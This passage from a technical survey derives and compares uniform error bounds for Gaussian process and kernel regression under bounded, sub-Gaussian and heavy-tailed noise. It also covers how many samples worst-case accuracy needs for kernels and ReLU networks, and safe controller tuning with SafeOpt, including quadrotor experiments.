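where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of Gaussian process regression with noise variance σ². The lower limit is m(x) − β · s(x). Here σ is just a number to be tuned, and it need not describe the real noise. Every value gives a valid limit, and the main theorem of Lahr and colleagues is that the best value, chosen separately for each x and for each of the two limits, gives the tightest limit possible. The search over n weights has become a search over one number.

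Two errors of at most 0.1 have an energy of at most 0.02. With σ² = 0.02, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.226 at x = 0.5, almost the same as the 1.225 from the full optimisation. The gap widens with more data. A hundred errors of at most 0.1 have an energy of at most 1, but an energy limit of 1 also allows one reading to be wrong by 1 and the rest to be exact. The upper limit from the energy formula must cover that case even if the engineer knows it can't happen.

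Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, bring the two kinds of limit under one formula. They allow any number of quadratic constraints on the errors and give each constraint its own σ. One constraint on the sum of squares recovers the energy bound. One constraint per reading recovers the bound of Scharnhorst and colleagues, with

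β² = B² + Σ ε²/σᵢ² − yᵀ(K + D)⁻¹y,

where D is the diagonal matrix of the σᵢ². Again every choice of the σᵢ gives a valid limit and the best choice gives the tightest one. The limit is not a convex function of the σᵢ, but any point where its gradient vanishes is a global minimum, so ordinary gradient descent can't get stuck at a merely local one. Two older closed-form bounds turn out to be the same formula with all the σᵢ fixed in advance, at ε in one case and at √n · ε in the other, which accounts for their looseness.

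The test problem was a simulated quadrotor whose acceleration depends on its tilt angle. Wind disturbed the measurements by at most 4 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Scores for each method ranged from 0, for the tightest possible bound, to 1, for a bound no tighter than one computed without data.

| Method, with 1,000 measurements | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Full convex problem | 0.00 | 303 s |
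| Gradient descent on the σᵢ, 100 steps | 0.15 | 5.1 s |
| Algorithm of Scharnhorst and colleagues, same limit of 4 in every direction | 0.19 | 2.7 s |
| Closed-form bound of Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, same limit | 0.71 | 0.05 s |

With 100 measurements, gradient descent got within 0.03 of the optimum everywhere but took 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.7 for the full solver. With 1,000 measurements, it had not finished after 100 steps. This was because the best value was infinite for more than 95% of the σᵢ, which means the corresponding measurements do not affect the tightest bound at that input.

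### Why a 95% band is not enough

Limits of this kind allow for the worst errors and don't account for the tendency of random errors to cancel. If the errors are random, Gaussian process regression provides the band m(x) ± 1.96s(x), but its 95% coverage holds only for one input at a time and on average over functions drawn from the prior, and both limitations can be severe.

Suppose the engineer checks 100 settings far enough apart that the values of f there are nearly independent. Even if f is a draw from the prior, the chance that all 100 values fall inside the band is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An engineer who recomputes the band after every trial has even more chances to be wrong.

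The noise-free example shows that the band's coverage at a given input can be 0% for a particular function. For B = 2, the error is at most 1.73 times the power function, so the band, at 1.96 times, contains every function the assumption allows, at every input. For B = 3, the factor rises to √(9 − 1.018) ≈ 2.83. Some function of norm 3 therefore passes through both readings and lies 0.49 above the prediction at x = 0.5, where the band extends only 0.34. Without noise, repeating the experiment produces the same readings and the same band, so the band misses this function at x = 0.5 every time.

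What decides between these two outcomes is B, which appears nowhere in the Bayesian formula. A frequentist bound brings it in by replacing 1.96 with a factor β. Fiedler and colleagues require β to be such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise,

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ β · s(x) for every input x and after every trial.

Such a bound is called uniform, and δ is the failure rate that the engineer is prepared to accept. (Many implementations replace β with a guessed constant such as 2, and the section on safe exploration describes what can go wrong.)

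### From information gain to a determinant

The first such β came from research on bandits, problems in which a learner chooses inputs one at a time and tries to find the best. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2010), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, studied GP-UCB, a method that always tries the input with the highest upper limit. Their β depends on the information gain, which measures how much a set of readings reveals about the function. In the Gaussian process model with noise variance σ², it equals

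½ ln det(I + K/σ²).

For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1 and σ² = 0.01, ten readings at the same setting have an information gain of ½ ln 1001 ≈ 3.5. The gain rises to 5 ln 101 ≈ 23.1 if the settings are so far apart that the kernel between any two is practically zero. The maximum information gain γₙ is the largest gain that any n inputs can achieve.

That first bound required errors of limited size, and *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) calls it "quite loose". Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, improved it to

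β = B + R√(2(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

for regression with an assumed noise variance of about 1 or more. The number R describes the real noise. It is a number such that, given everything that has happened before, the average of exp(te) over the next error e is at most exp(R²t²/2) for every real t. Errors that satisfy this are called R-sub-Gaussian. They have mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Mean-zero errors that never exceed R in size also qualify.

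The maximum information gain γₙ is useful for proving rates. According to *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020), the regret of GP-UCB over T trials grows like √(γT) when f is a draw from the prior and like γ√T when f is a fixed function in the RKHS, up to logarithmic factors. But γₙ is awkward for an engineer who needs a numerical bound. Computing it means searching over all possible sets of inputs, and the known upper bounds on it are mostly asymptotic. It also assumes the most informative readings possible, even if the actual readings were all repeats at one input.

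The remedy is to skip the last step of the proof and keep the determinant for the inputs that the engineer really used. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe did this in 2021. Fiedler and colleagues later pointed out that a slightly better version already followed from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, which machine learning researchers had seldom used and which Whitehouse and colleagues (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, rediscovered. It reads

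β = B + (R/σ) · √(ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

In this formula:

- B is the norm bound, with ‖f‖ ≤ B.
- R is the sub-Gaussian constant of the real noise.
- σ² is the noise variance that the user puts into the regression, the same one as in m(x) and s(x). It need not equal R².
- K is the n × n matrix of kernel values at the inputs measured so far, and I is the identity matrix.
- δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails at any input after any trial.

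The engineer may choose each input in the light of earlier readings, which safe exploration requires. (Anyone who implements the formula from the 2021 paper should know that it is printed there without the division by σ, which makes β too small when σ is below 1.)

To see why one β serves all inputs, write the prediction as m(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ, with weights w = (K + σ²I)⁻¹kₙ(x), and let eᵢ be the error in the i-th reading. Then

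f(x) − m(x) = [f(x) − Σ wᵢf(xᵢ)] − Σ wᵢeᵢ.

The bracket would be there even with perfect readings. It is at most B · s(x), by the inequality for weighted sums. For the noise term, Cauchy–Schwarz gives

|Σ wᵢeᵢ| ≤ s(x) · √(eᵀK(K + σ²I)⁻¹e)/σ.

The square root does not depend on x, so a single probabilistic bound on it covers every input. Abbasi-Yadkori's result shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it stays below R√(ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ)) for all n simultaneously.

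With B = 2, R = σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, β is about 6.0 after ten readings at one setting and about 9.4 after ten widely spaced readings. Both values are far above 1.96, but the bound still becomes tight with enough data. After 10,000 readings at one setting, β has risen only to 6.8 and s(x) has fallen to 0.001, so the error there is at most 0.007.

A limit on the noise energy can't guarantee that the error bound keeps shrinking as readings accumulate. Suppose the 10,000 readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the engineer knows only that the errors have a mean square of at most 0.1². The true value can then be as far as √(0.1² − 0.05²) ≈ 0.087 from the average, however many readings there are. In simulations by Lahr, Köhler and colleagues with 1 to 1,000 readings, their bounds were much tighter than the determinant bound when data were scarce, but stopped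 improving while the determinant bound continued to shrink.

The extra precision depends on the errors averaging to zero. If the sensor reads 0.05 too high every time, the 10,000 readings converge on the wrong value and an error limit of 0.007 is false. The energy limit of 0.087 still holds, because it allows for biased or correlated errors. I think an engineer with a few dozen trials and a sensor of uncertain calibration would lose little by using the worst-case bounds.

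### Separating missing data from noise

The determinant bound can be looser than the value bound, which uses no data. In the two-point example, with R = σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, β is 6.24 and s(2) is 0.745, so the determinant bound allows an error of 4.65 at x = 2. The value bound limits f(2) to between −2 and 2, so predicting 0 there guarantees an error of at most 2.

The cause is the Cauchy–Schwarz step for the noise. Far from the data the weights wᵢ are close to zero, so errors in the readings barely affect the prediction. The standard deviation s(x), however, is at its largest there, and the determinant bound multiplies it by a factor that includes the noise. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe avoided this in a second bound, for independent errors and inputs chosen in advance:

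B · s(x) + R|w| · √(n + 2√(n ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where |w| is the ordinary length of the weight vector. The noise now enters through |w|, which is small wherever noise matters little. For the two-point example, the bounds compare as follows.

| Bound | What it assumes about the errors | Limit at x = 0.5 | Limit at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value bound, no data used | nothing | ±2 | ±2 |
| Interpolation | no errors | ±0.30 | ±1.28 |
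| Convex optimisation | each at most 0.1 | ±0.41 | ±1.40 |
| Determinant β, 99% | sub-Gaussian, R = 0.1 | ±1.19 | ±4.65 |
| Separate noise term, 99% | independent, R = 0.1 | ±0.70 | ±1.86 |
| Bayesian band, 95% at each input | normal, standard deviation 0.1 | ±0.37 | ±1.46 |

(For the convex optimisation, the figures are half the width of the interval, which is not centred on m(x).)

The separate noise term becomes a problem with many readings because the factor multiplying R|w| has n under a square root. With δ = 0.01, this factor is 4.2 for two readings and 33.8 for a thousand. It grows because the proof bounds the length of the whole error vector, as if all the errors could line up with the weights.

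Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, remove this growth by looking at the sum Σ wᵢeᵢ directly. At one fixed input it is a weighted sum of independent errors, so it is itself sub-Gaussian, with constant R|w|. It therefore exceeds R|w|√(2 ln(2/δ)) with probability at most δ, whatever n is. This covers a single input, and making it uniform takes extra work. They lay an imaginary grid of Z points over the inputs, divide the permitted failure probability among the grid points, and add a small term Δ for the distance between an arbitrary input and the nearest grid point. For a fixed number of readings the result is

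|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ B · √(s(x)² − σ²|w|²) + R|w| · √(2 ln(4Z/δ)) + Δ.

The first term is the error from lack of data and is slightly tighter than the B · s(x) in earlier bounds. The second term is the error from noise. The grid can be extremely fine because the bound depends only on the logarithm of Z, and using the bound doesn't require building the grid. With a hundred million grid points and δ = 0.01, the factor multiplying R|w| is 7.0 for any number of readings. The 2021 factor is smaller up to about 20 readings and larger after that. For a guarantee that holds after every trial, the new factor also depends on n, but only through a logarithm.

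The grid argument needs a kernel that changes gradually between nearby inputs, as the Gaussian and Matérn kernels do. It also makes the bound depend on the number of input dimensions, because covering a higher-dimensional space takes many more grid points.

Teutsch and colleagues measured the gain by computing the total size of the uncertainty region. They used B = 5, δ = 0.001, error limits from 0.01 to 1, one to three input dimensions and up to 1,000 readings, with 100 runs per setting. Their bound gave a smaller region than the determinant bound in every setting, and the advantage grew with the number of dimensions. The 2021 bound with the separate noise term did up to 7.5% better than theirs when data were scarce, but worse with more data.

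The margin over the determinant bound may be smaller than reported. Teutsch and colleagues print that bound with the term 2 ln det(I + K/σ²), but ln det(I + K/σ²) is enough. If their code follows the printed formula, the noise part of the bound is up to √2 times too wide. The bound's defect far from the data remains even with the tighter formula, which gave the figures of 4.65 and 1.86 in the table above.

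### Heavier tails and a control test

Because the noise now has its own term, the user can replace that term to suit different kinds of noise, and Teutsch and colleagues do this for several. If the errors have a known size limit and a much smaller standard deviation, a sharper inequality uses both, which helps when there are many readings. For correlated errors, a matrix that limits their joint variation replaces R. Another version covers sub-exponential errors, whose tails fall off only exponentially. Some distributions that fit wind power forecast errors are sub-exponential.

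The weakest of these assumptions is that only the variance of the noise is known, and it makes the factor on the noise much larger. At a single input with δ = 0.001, the factor is 3.9 for sub-Gaussian errors and 31.6 for errors with only a known variance. When δ is spread over a hundred million grid points, the first becomes 7.3 and the second about 447,000, because the second grows with √Z instead of a logarithm. The user therefore has to use a coarse grid, which makes Δ large. Another option is to replace extreme readings with zero before fitting, but setting the cut-off requires a limit on the size of the readings, and therefore on f.

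They also tested the bounds in a control problem. The state of a system is a number x, and the controller picks an input u between −2.05 and 2.05. The next state is 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), and it must not fall below 0.05x. The controller does not know the function f(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x), so it assumes the lowest value that the error bound permits, which is the estimate m(x) minus the bound. It can find a safe input only if the bound at x is at most 1.05 + 0.45x + m(x). This condition is easy to meet for positive x and hard to meet near x = −2. The success rate is the share of 1,000 test states between −2 and 2 for which a safe input exists.

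With sub-Gaussian noise, the determinant bound had the lowest success rate. The 2021 bound's success rate was at first higher than the new bound's by less than 1.1%, but the new bound's became higher as data accumulated. After 1,000 readings, the new bound gave control costs close to those of a controller that knows f exactly.

With chi-squared noise, which is sub-exponential, the version designed for such noise reached a success rate of 71.6%. The version that replaces extreme readings fell to 0% after 50 readings because its bound widened as data came in. Neither the variance-only version nor an earlier bound for heavy tails by Chowdhury and Gopalan ever found a safe input.

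These success rates help compare the widths of the bounds, but they don't demonstrate safety, because the norm bound in the sub-Gaussian test, B = 1, is too small. At x = 0.157 and x = −0.157, f equals about 0.976 and −0.976. The kernel in the test is exp(−(x − x')²/0.005), so its value between these two inputs is practically zero, and the noise-free formulas give the interpolant through the two points a squared norm of 0.976² + 0.976² ≈ 1.9. The norm of f is at least as large as the interpolant's norm, about 1.38. A valid B would widen all three bounds and lower their success rates.

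## How much data a guarantee at every input needs

The bounds in the previous section can be computed once the trials are done. Someone planning an experiment also wants to know beforehand how many trials will bring the error below a given limit. The number depends heavily on whether the error must stay below the limit on average or at every input.

In *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 uniformly distributed samples of the one-variable function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). The network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, 68 times as much.

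Suppose a model with these errors predicts a performance of 1.6 for a new controller setting, and the safety threshold is 1.5. The margin of 0.1 is 36 times the average error, yet the true performance could be 1.41. The engineer cannot count on such errors being rare, because an optimiser selects settings with unusually good predictions, which tend to be ones where the model overestimates performance, and an adversary searches for the errors deliberately.

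A norm bound connects the two kinds of error. Take the kernel min(x, x') on the unit interval, whose squared norm is the integral of the squared slope. Since f(0) = 0, the value f(x)² is twice the integral of f times its slope, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

|f(x)| ≤ √(2 · ‖f‖ · root-mean-square of f).

This also limits the error of a prediction. If the error has norm at most 2 and a root-mean-square of 0.01, it is at most 0.2 everywhere. Halving that limit requires cutting the root-mean-square error by a factor of four. With more input variables, a tall spike can add less to the average error, so a small average error gives a weaker limit on the largest error.

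### What n samples leave undetermined

Suppose the samples are free of noise and ‖f‖ ≤ 1. The smallest error that any method can guarantee at x is then the power function P(x), the distance from the bump at x to the space spanned by the n bumps at the data points. Now average P(x)² over all inputs. This is the mean squared distance of the kernel's bumps from an n-dimensional space, and principal component analysis tells us which space makes it smallest: the one spanned by the first n eigenfunctions. Even that space leaves the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, which we call the tail sum. The largest value of P(x)² is at least its average, so

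largest error ≥ √(μₙ₊₁ + μₙ₊₂ + …).

This lower bound holds for every method and every choice of samples. For the kernel min(x, x') and 100 samples, it equals 0.032. Evenly spaced samples give a largest error of 0.05, so here the bound is close to the best achievable error. A norm bound of B multiplies both figures by B.

In *The L^∞ Learnability of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Chen, Long and Wu (2023) prove a similar lower bound, up to a constant, for noisy data. They compare the zero function with a function f whose root-mean-square over the sampled inputs is at most σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. No test on n readings can reliably distinguish the two. If f has a high peak, any method must therefore have an error of at least a fixed fraction of the peak's height on one of the two functions.

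A small average error takes far less data. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, show that for any kernel where k(x, x) has a finite average W, 4n well-chosen noise-free samples give a root-mean-square error of at most 9√(W/n). If k(x, x) = 1, 32,400 such samples bring this error down to at most 0.1, however many inputs there are.

By comparison, for the Gaussian kernel exp(−|x − x'|²/2) on the unit sphere, the tail sum shows that an error of 0.1 at every point requires at least 2.5 million samples in 100 dimensions and at least 24 billion in 1,000. Polynomials of degree 4 account for about 1.5% of the kernel's eigenvalue sum in both cases, but that share is spread over roughly d⁴/24 eigenfunctions, where d is the dimension. A stricter limit on the error makes higher-degree polynomials matter too, which introduces higher powers of d. Chen and colleagues prove that no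 bound of the form dᵃ/nᵇ, with a and b independent of d, holds for this kernel's tail sum.

### Smooth and rough activations

Some kernels do better. An activation is the nonlinear function σ that each unit of a neural network applies to its input. Averaging σ(v·x)σ(v·x') over random unit vectors v gives a kernel, which corresponds to an infinitely wide network with a random, fixed first layer. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid and softplus, the tail sum after n eigenvalues is at most a constant divided by n, with a constant that does not depend on d. Chen and colleagues deduce that the largest error is at most a constant times

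d^(1/4) · n^(−1/8).

The theorem assumes that the kernel depends only on x·x', that the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, and that the noise is sub-Gaussian with mean zero. The true function has norm at most 1, and the method minimises the squared error over functions that also have norm at most 1. Safe exploration violates the input assumption because its trials are neither independent nor uniformly distributed.

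Halving this error limit takes 2⁸ = 256 times as much data. If we ignore the constant, reaching an error of ε takes d²/ε⁸ samples, which is 10¹² for d = 100 inputs and an error of 0.1. The number of samples grows only polynomially with dimension, but it is still more than most experiments can collect.

Much of that data requirement may come from the proof. In *A duality framework for analyzing random feature and two-layer neural networks* (Chen, Long and Wu, 2025), the same three researchers obtain faster rates for kernels whose eigenfunctions all stay below a common limit. If the j-th eigenvalue falls like 1/j², the tail sum is again of order 1/n. Without noise, interpolation then needs about 4 times the data to halve its largest error, and no method can do better. With noise, halving the error takes at least 16 times the data with any method, and about 64 times under the known guarantee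 for kernel ridge regression. The assumption on eigenfunctions excludes the kernels on the sphere, although Chen and colleagues expect similar results under other conditions.

The ReLU activation, max(0, t), has a kink at zero, and its kernel's eigenvalues fall much more slowly. The largest error shrinks no faster than n^(−3/(2(d−1))), even without noise. Halving that error takes at least 64 times the data for 10 inputs and 7 × 10¹⁹ times for 100. This exponential growth in the data needed as the number of inputs increases is called the curse of dimensionality.

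### Why ReLU networks are hard to learn everywhere

Berner and colleagues prove a lower bound for networks themselves. Their class contains all ReLU networks with d inputs between 0 and 1, L layers of width at most 3d, and weights and biases between −c and c. Any method that recovers every network in the class to within ε at every input needs at least

n ≥ (c^L · (3d)^(L−1) / (1536 · d · ε))^d

samples. For d = 15, c = 2, L = 7 and ε = 1/1024, this is about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. If only the mean squared error had to be small, a number of samples polynomial in d would be enough.

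The proof uses a bump that lies between the samples. Any n samples leave an empty cube with a width of order n^(−1/d), and a small ReLU network can produce a bump that is zero outside that cube. All the sampled values are then zero, so the learner cannot distinguish the bump from its negative. Whatever the learner predicts, its error for one of the two is at least the height of the bump.

Choosing each sample based on earlier readings doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the bump. For any such method, we can run it on the zero function and then place the bump in a gap between the points it sampled. When we run the method on the bump, its first reading is again zero, so it chooses the same second point, and so on through the whole sequence without finding the bump. Random sampling doesn't avoid the problem either, because any n points miss at least half of the bumps on a sufficiently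 fine grid.

Noise-free kernel interpolation has the same limitation, because the values of the readings don't affect the power function and so can't help identify where the next reading would reduce it most.

### Comparing like with like

The two classes are not equally large, and the figure of 10¹⁶⁰ depends heavily on scale, so these results do not show that kernel models can be learned everywhere and networks cannot. If every weight in the example is 2 and every bias is zero, the network computes 2⁷ · 45⁶ · (x₁ + … + x₁₅), which reaches 1.6 × 10¹³. An error of 1/1024 on such a function is smaller than the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. The lower bound falls below one sample for errors above 4.6 × 10⁷, about three millionths of that largest value.

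A tighter limit on the weights makes this figure much smaller. If the squared weights in each layer sum to at most 2², the network's slope is at most 2⁷ = 128. For ε = 1/1024, the bound is then about 7 × 10¹⁵ samples. For errors above 0.011, the bound gives no useful limit.

The dependence on dimension remains after this change. Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound that uses only the limit on the network's slope, and in both bounds the error shrinks like n^(−1/d). Krieg and Ullrich show the same rate for the class of all functions with slope at most 1. In the worst case, then, knowing that a function is a ReLU network gives no better rate than knowing a limit on its slope.

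The bump argument also works for the Matérn kernels recommended earlier. A bump of height h and width w has a norm proportional to h/w^ν for small w, so the tallest bump that fits between n samples has height of order B · n^(−ν/d). Interpolation from evenly spread samples achieves this rate. The table shows how many times more noise-free data it takes to halve the largest error once the samples are dense.

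| Class of functions | 2 inputs | 6 inputs | 15 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn kernel, ν = 1/2 | 16 | 4,096 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| ReLU networks with bounded weights | 4 | 64 | 32,768 |
| Matérn kernel, ν = 3/2 | 2.5 | 16 | 1,024 |
| ReLU kernel on the sphere (at least) | 1.6 | 10 | 645 |
| Matérn kernel, ν = 5/2 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 64 |

The network class lies between two ordinary kernels, so most of the contrast between the headline results comes from comparing smooth functions with rough ones. An engineer who picks a low Matérn order to allow for kinks needs much more data. With six settings, lowering ν from 5/2 to 1/2 raises the factor from about 5 to 4,096.

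The duality framework of Chen and colleagues allows a comparison of random feature models and two-layer networks with the same activation. Let φ(x, v) be the output of one unit with inner weights v, for example max(0, v·x). A random feature model draws the inner weights from a fixed distribution and fits only the outer weights a(v), so f(x) is the average of a(v)φ(x, v). With infinitely many units this is a kernel model, and its norm is the smallest root-mean-square of a(v) that produces f. A two-layer network also fits the inner weights, and its norm, called the Barron norm, is the total absolute outer weight.

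Now suppose that f is zero at every sample. For any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, we can subtract Σ cᵢf(xᵢ) from f(x) without changing it, so f(x) depends only on the outer weights and the difference

φ(x, v) − Σ cᵢφ(xᵢ, v).

The highest value that f can reach at x with norm at most 1 is the size of this difference under the best choice of the cᵢ. For the kernel model, size means the root-mean-square over v, and for the two-layer network it means the maximum over v. The question of how much n samples leave undetermined has become a question of how well n features approximate another feature. (The power function is the kernel case of this duality.)

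A maximum is never smaller than a root-mean-square, so the network class is at least as hard to learn at every input as the kernel class with the same activation. Chen and colleagues show that the Barron space is the union of the RKHSs for all possible distributions of inner weights. The curse of dimensionality for the ReLU kernel therefore applies to two-layer ReLU networks as well. Berner and colleagues expect that determining whether deep networks with smooth activations escape it will take substantially new methods.

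### Hard functions and typical ones

All these lower bounds concern the hardest function in a class. Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical networks are as hard to learn, but they ran 8,640 experiments in which one network learned from samples of another with random weights, using one or three inputs and up to 100,000 samples. In one example with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027, about 11 times the average of 0.00024, because the target had spikes between the samples. So the gap appears for random networks too, but a gap of this size with so few inputs is weak evidence for exponential growth in high dimensions.

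A guarantee must cover the hardest function in the class, however unusual, unless the engineer can rule that function out. Krieg and Ullrich write that prior knowledge about the unknown function defines the class, and that the worst error over the class is the smallest error bound anyone can guarantee from that knowledge. Guaranteeing the same error with less data therefore requires a smaller class.

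Functions that are easy to approximate with networks can still need many samples to learn accurately at every input. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, study functions that ReLU networks with N nonzero weights can approximate to within N^(−α). However large α is, the largest error that can be guaranteed from n samples shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/d), so matching the networks' accuracy can take far more than N samples. For the root-mean-square error, they lower the upper bound on the exponent from 3/2 to 1/2 + 1/d, so in high dimensions this error shrinks at best slightly faster than 1/√n.

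Their proof relies on a random point having at least an even chance of differing from each sample by more than ¼ · n^(−1/d) in at least one coordinate. With a million samples and 15 inputs, that distance is about a tenth of the full range. When the input is itself a function, as in learning to solve differential equations, they show that the largest error over a compact set of inputs does not shrink like any power of n.

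Even for very smooth functions, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, d. Krieg and Ullrich cite a result for functions whose partial derivatives of every order are at most 1. For even d, guaranteeing any error below 1 everywhere takes at least 2^(d/2) samples, which is about 10¹⁵ when d = 100. Randomised methods also need exponentially many samples for this class.

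More specific knowledge of the target function can narrow the gap between what networks can represent and what they can learn. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) proves that for certain smooth targets, minimising a regularised loss over a specified class of networks gives near-optimal error rates. These networks approximate polynomials and only their last layer is trained, so they are closer to a model with fixed features than to ordinary deep learning. *Reconstruction of frequency-localized functions from pointwise samples* (2025) gives a similar theorem, with an explicit sample count, for functions of one to three inputs that are well approximated by waves in a limited frequency band.

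Krieg and Ullrich list other structures that can remove the exponential growth, such as products of one-input functions, functions that vary in only one direction, and sums of functions that each depend on a few inputs. A kernel can have such a structure built in. Take 100 inputs between 0 and 1 and the kernel

k(x, x') = (1/100) Σ min(xᵢ, x'ᵢ).

The RKHS of this additive kernel contains only sums of one-input functions that are zero at zero. The engineer can therefore vary one input at a time, holding the others at zero, and take 25 evenly spaced readings along each. With 100 inputs, this takes 2,500 trials. If the readings have no noise, they guarantee an error of at most 0.1 everywhere for every function of norm at most 1. Halving this error takes four times as many trials, regardless of the number of inputs.

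These 2,500 trials are enough only if the inputs do not interact. If the true function also contains the term x₁x₂, it cannot be detected from the data, because at least one of the two inputs is zero in every trial, which makes the term zero too. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the term adds 1 to the performance, which is ten times the guaranteed error.

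## Exploring and controlling a system within safety limits

The sample counts in the previous section apply when the engineer can measure wherever a measurement helps most. On a real machine, some of those trials would cause damage, so every trial has to stay above the safety threshold. The threshold can apply, for example, to a robot's tracking accuracy or a patient's comfort during treatment.

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses the error bounds described above to explore and control a system within safety limits. Fiedler and colleagues list applications in controller tuning, robot learning and deep brain stimulation.

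### SafeOpt step by step

The user supplies a finite list of candidate settings, at least one setting known to be safe, the threshold h and a slope limit L. The slope limit means that the performance at two settings differs by at most L times the distance between them. SafeOpt then repeats five steps:

1. Compute a lower limit l(x) = m(x) − βs(x) and an upper limit u(x) = m(x) + βs(x) for every setting. If an earlier round gave a tighter limit, keep that one.
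2. Add to the safe set every setting x' for which some safe setting x satisfies l(x) − L|x − x'| ≥ h.
3. Find the potential expanders. These are the safe settings x for which u(x) − L|x − x'| ≥ h for some x' outside the safe set. If a trial at x went as well as the upper limit allows, it would prove x' safe.
4. Find the potential maximisers. These are the safe settings whose upper limit is at least as high as the best lower limit in the safe set, so they could still be the best.
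5. Among the expanders and maximisers, try the setting with the widest gap between its limits.

Choosing the setting with the widest gap in the whole safe set would also be safe, but it would use trials on settings that can neither be the best nor enlarge the safe set.

The controller example from the first section shows how the safe set grows. The kernel is Gaussian, the norm bound is B = 3, the threshold is 1.5, and a noise-free trial at setting 0 gave a performance of 2. With distances measured in bandwidths, the difference bound gives a slope limit of L = 3√2 ≈ 4.24, so every setting within 0.118 of zero is safe. The limits on performance are furthest apart at the two edges of this interval, where they are 1.60 and 2.34. If SafeOpt tries the right edge and measures 2.2, the slope limit extends the safe set on that side to 0.283.

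The safe set grows on the left too, although nobody has tried a setting there. The two readings put the performance at the old left edge between 1.68 and 1.82. The lower limit extends the safe set to −0.161, and the upper limit shows that the old left edge can't be the best setting. The gap between the limits is now widest at the new right edge, so the third trial goes there.

### What the theorem guarantees

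Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to several safety functions that can differ from the performance function. Their theorem assumes that:

- the unknown functions, treated as one function with an extra input that says which of them is meant, have a norm of at most B in the RKHS of the chosen kernel;
- the noise is sub-Gaussian with a known constant;
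- the slope limit is correct and the initial settings are safe;
- β comes from a valid formula.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the algorithm tries is safe and, after a finite number of trials, the setting it recommends performs within ε of the best one in the safely reachable set.

That set contains the settings that someone could prove safe by starting from the initial settings and applying the slope limit repeatedly, if they knew the safety functions to within ε. It can be much smaller than the set of all safe settings. If the best controller lies beyond a band of unsafe ones, SafeOpt will not find it, which is consistent with the theorem.

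The number of trials in the theorem is too large to help with planning. With 1,000 reachable settings, k(x, x) = 1, a noise constant of 0.1, B = 3 and ε = 0.1, it is more than 10 million. It is so large because the proof has to allow for a safe set that grows by one setting at a time, with a new batch of measurements before each step. The safety statement is much more useful because it applies from the first trial.

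SafeOpt is also limited because it needs a finite list of candidate settings. Engineers usually make this list by laying a grid over the parameters. With 100 values per parameter, the grid has a million points for three parameters and 10¹² for six. Fiedler and colleagues consider the unmodified method impractical beyond about three parameters.

### Tests on a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues used their version to tune a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small drone with four rotors. In the first test, the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the algorithm adjusted two gains of the drone's position controller. Each trial lasted five seconds. A setting counted as unsafe if it performed significantly worse than the initial controller, which was stable but slow. The permitted range deliberately included gains certain to cause a crash. In 30 trials the algorithm found a fast, smooth controller and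 never tried an unsafe setting.

The theorem doesn't cover this test. Berkenkamp and colleagues left out the slope limit and counted a setting as safe if its own lower limit was above the threshold. They prove that this change preserves safety when β is valid, although they can no longer guarantee that the algorithm explores the whole reachable set. But they also fixed β at 2, which gives up the safety guarantee. They say a constant β roughly limits the probability of failure in each round, but as with any Bayesian band, that holds only on average over functions drawn from the prior.

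In the second test, the algorithm tuned the time constant and damping of a more complex controller, and the only safety requirement was a limit on the average tracking error. The algorithm moved towards very aggressive settings because they track well on average, but those settings also amplify measurement noise. Berkenkamp and colleagues stopped the experiment after the drone's first serious crash. When they added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's angular velocity, the algorithm stopped expanding the safe set before reaching dangerous settings.

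The engineers had put the threshold on a quantity that did not measure the danger, so even an accurate error bound could not have prevented this crash. With both limits in place, the drone then learned to fly a circle. The algorithm treated flight speed as an additional input to the kernel, which let it reuse what it had learned at 1 metre per second and safely raise the speed to 1.8.

### How often a guessed β fails

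Fiedler and colleagues know of no SafeOpt implementation before theirs that used a valid β. The published ones set β to a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. To see whether this matters, they first checked how often a function leaves the band m(x) ± 2s(x), without running SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions of norm 10 from the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel and drew 10,000 data sets from each, with 100 noisy readings per data set. The model used the correct kernel. On average, a function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets.

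The standard deviation of this count was 3,882. The largest possible for a count between 0 and 10,000 with a mean of 2,727 is about 4,450, so the functions must fall mostly into two groups, those the band nearly always contains and those it nearly always misses. An engineer has only one function and can't tell from the band which group it belongs to.

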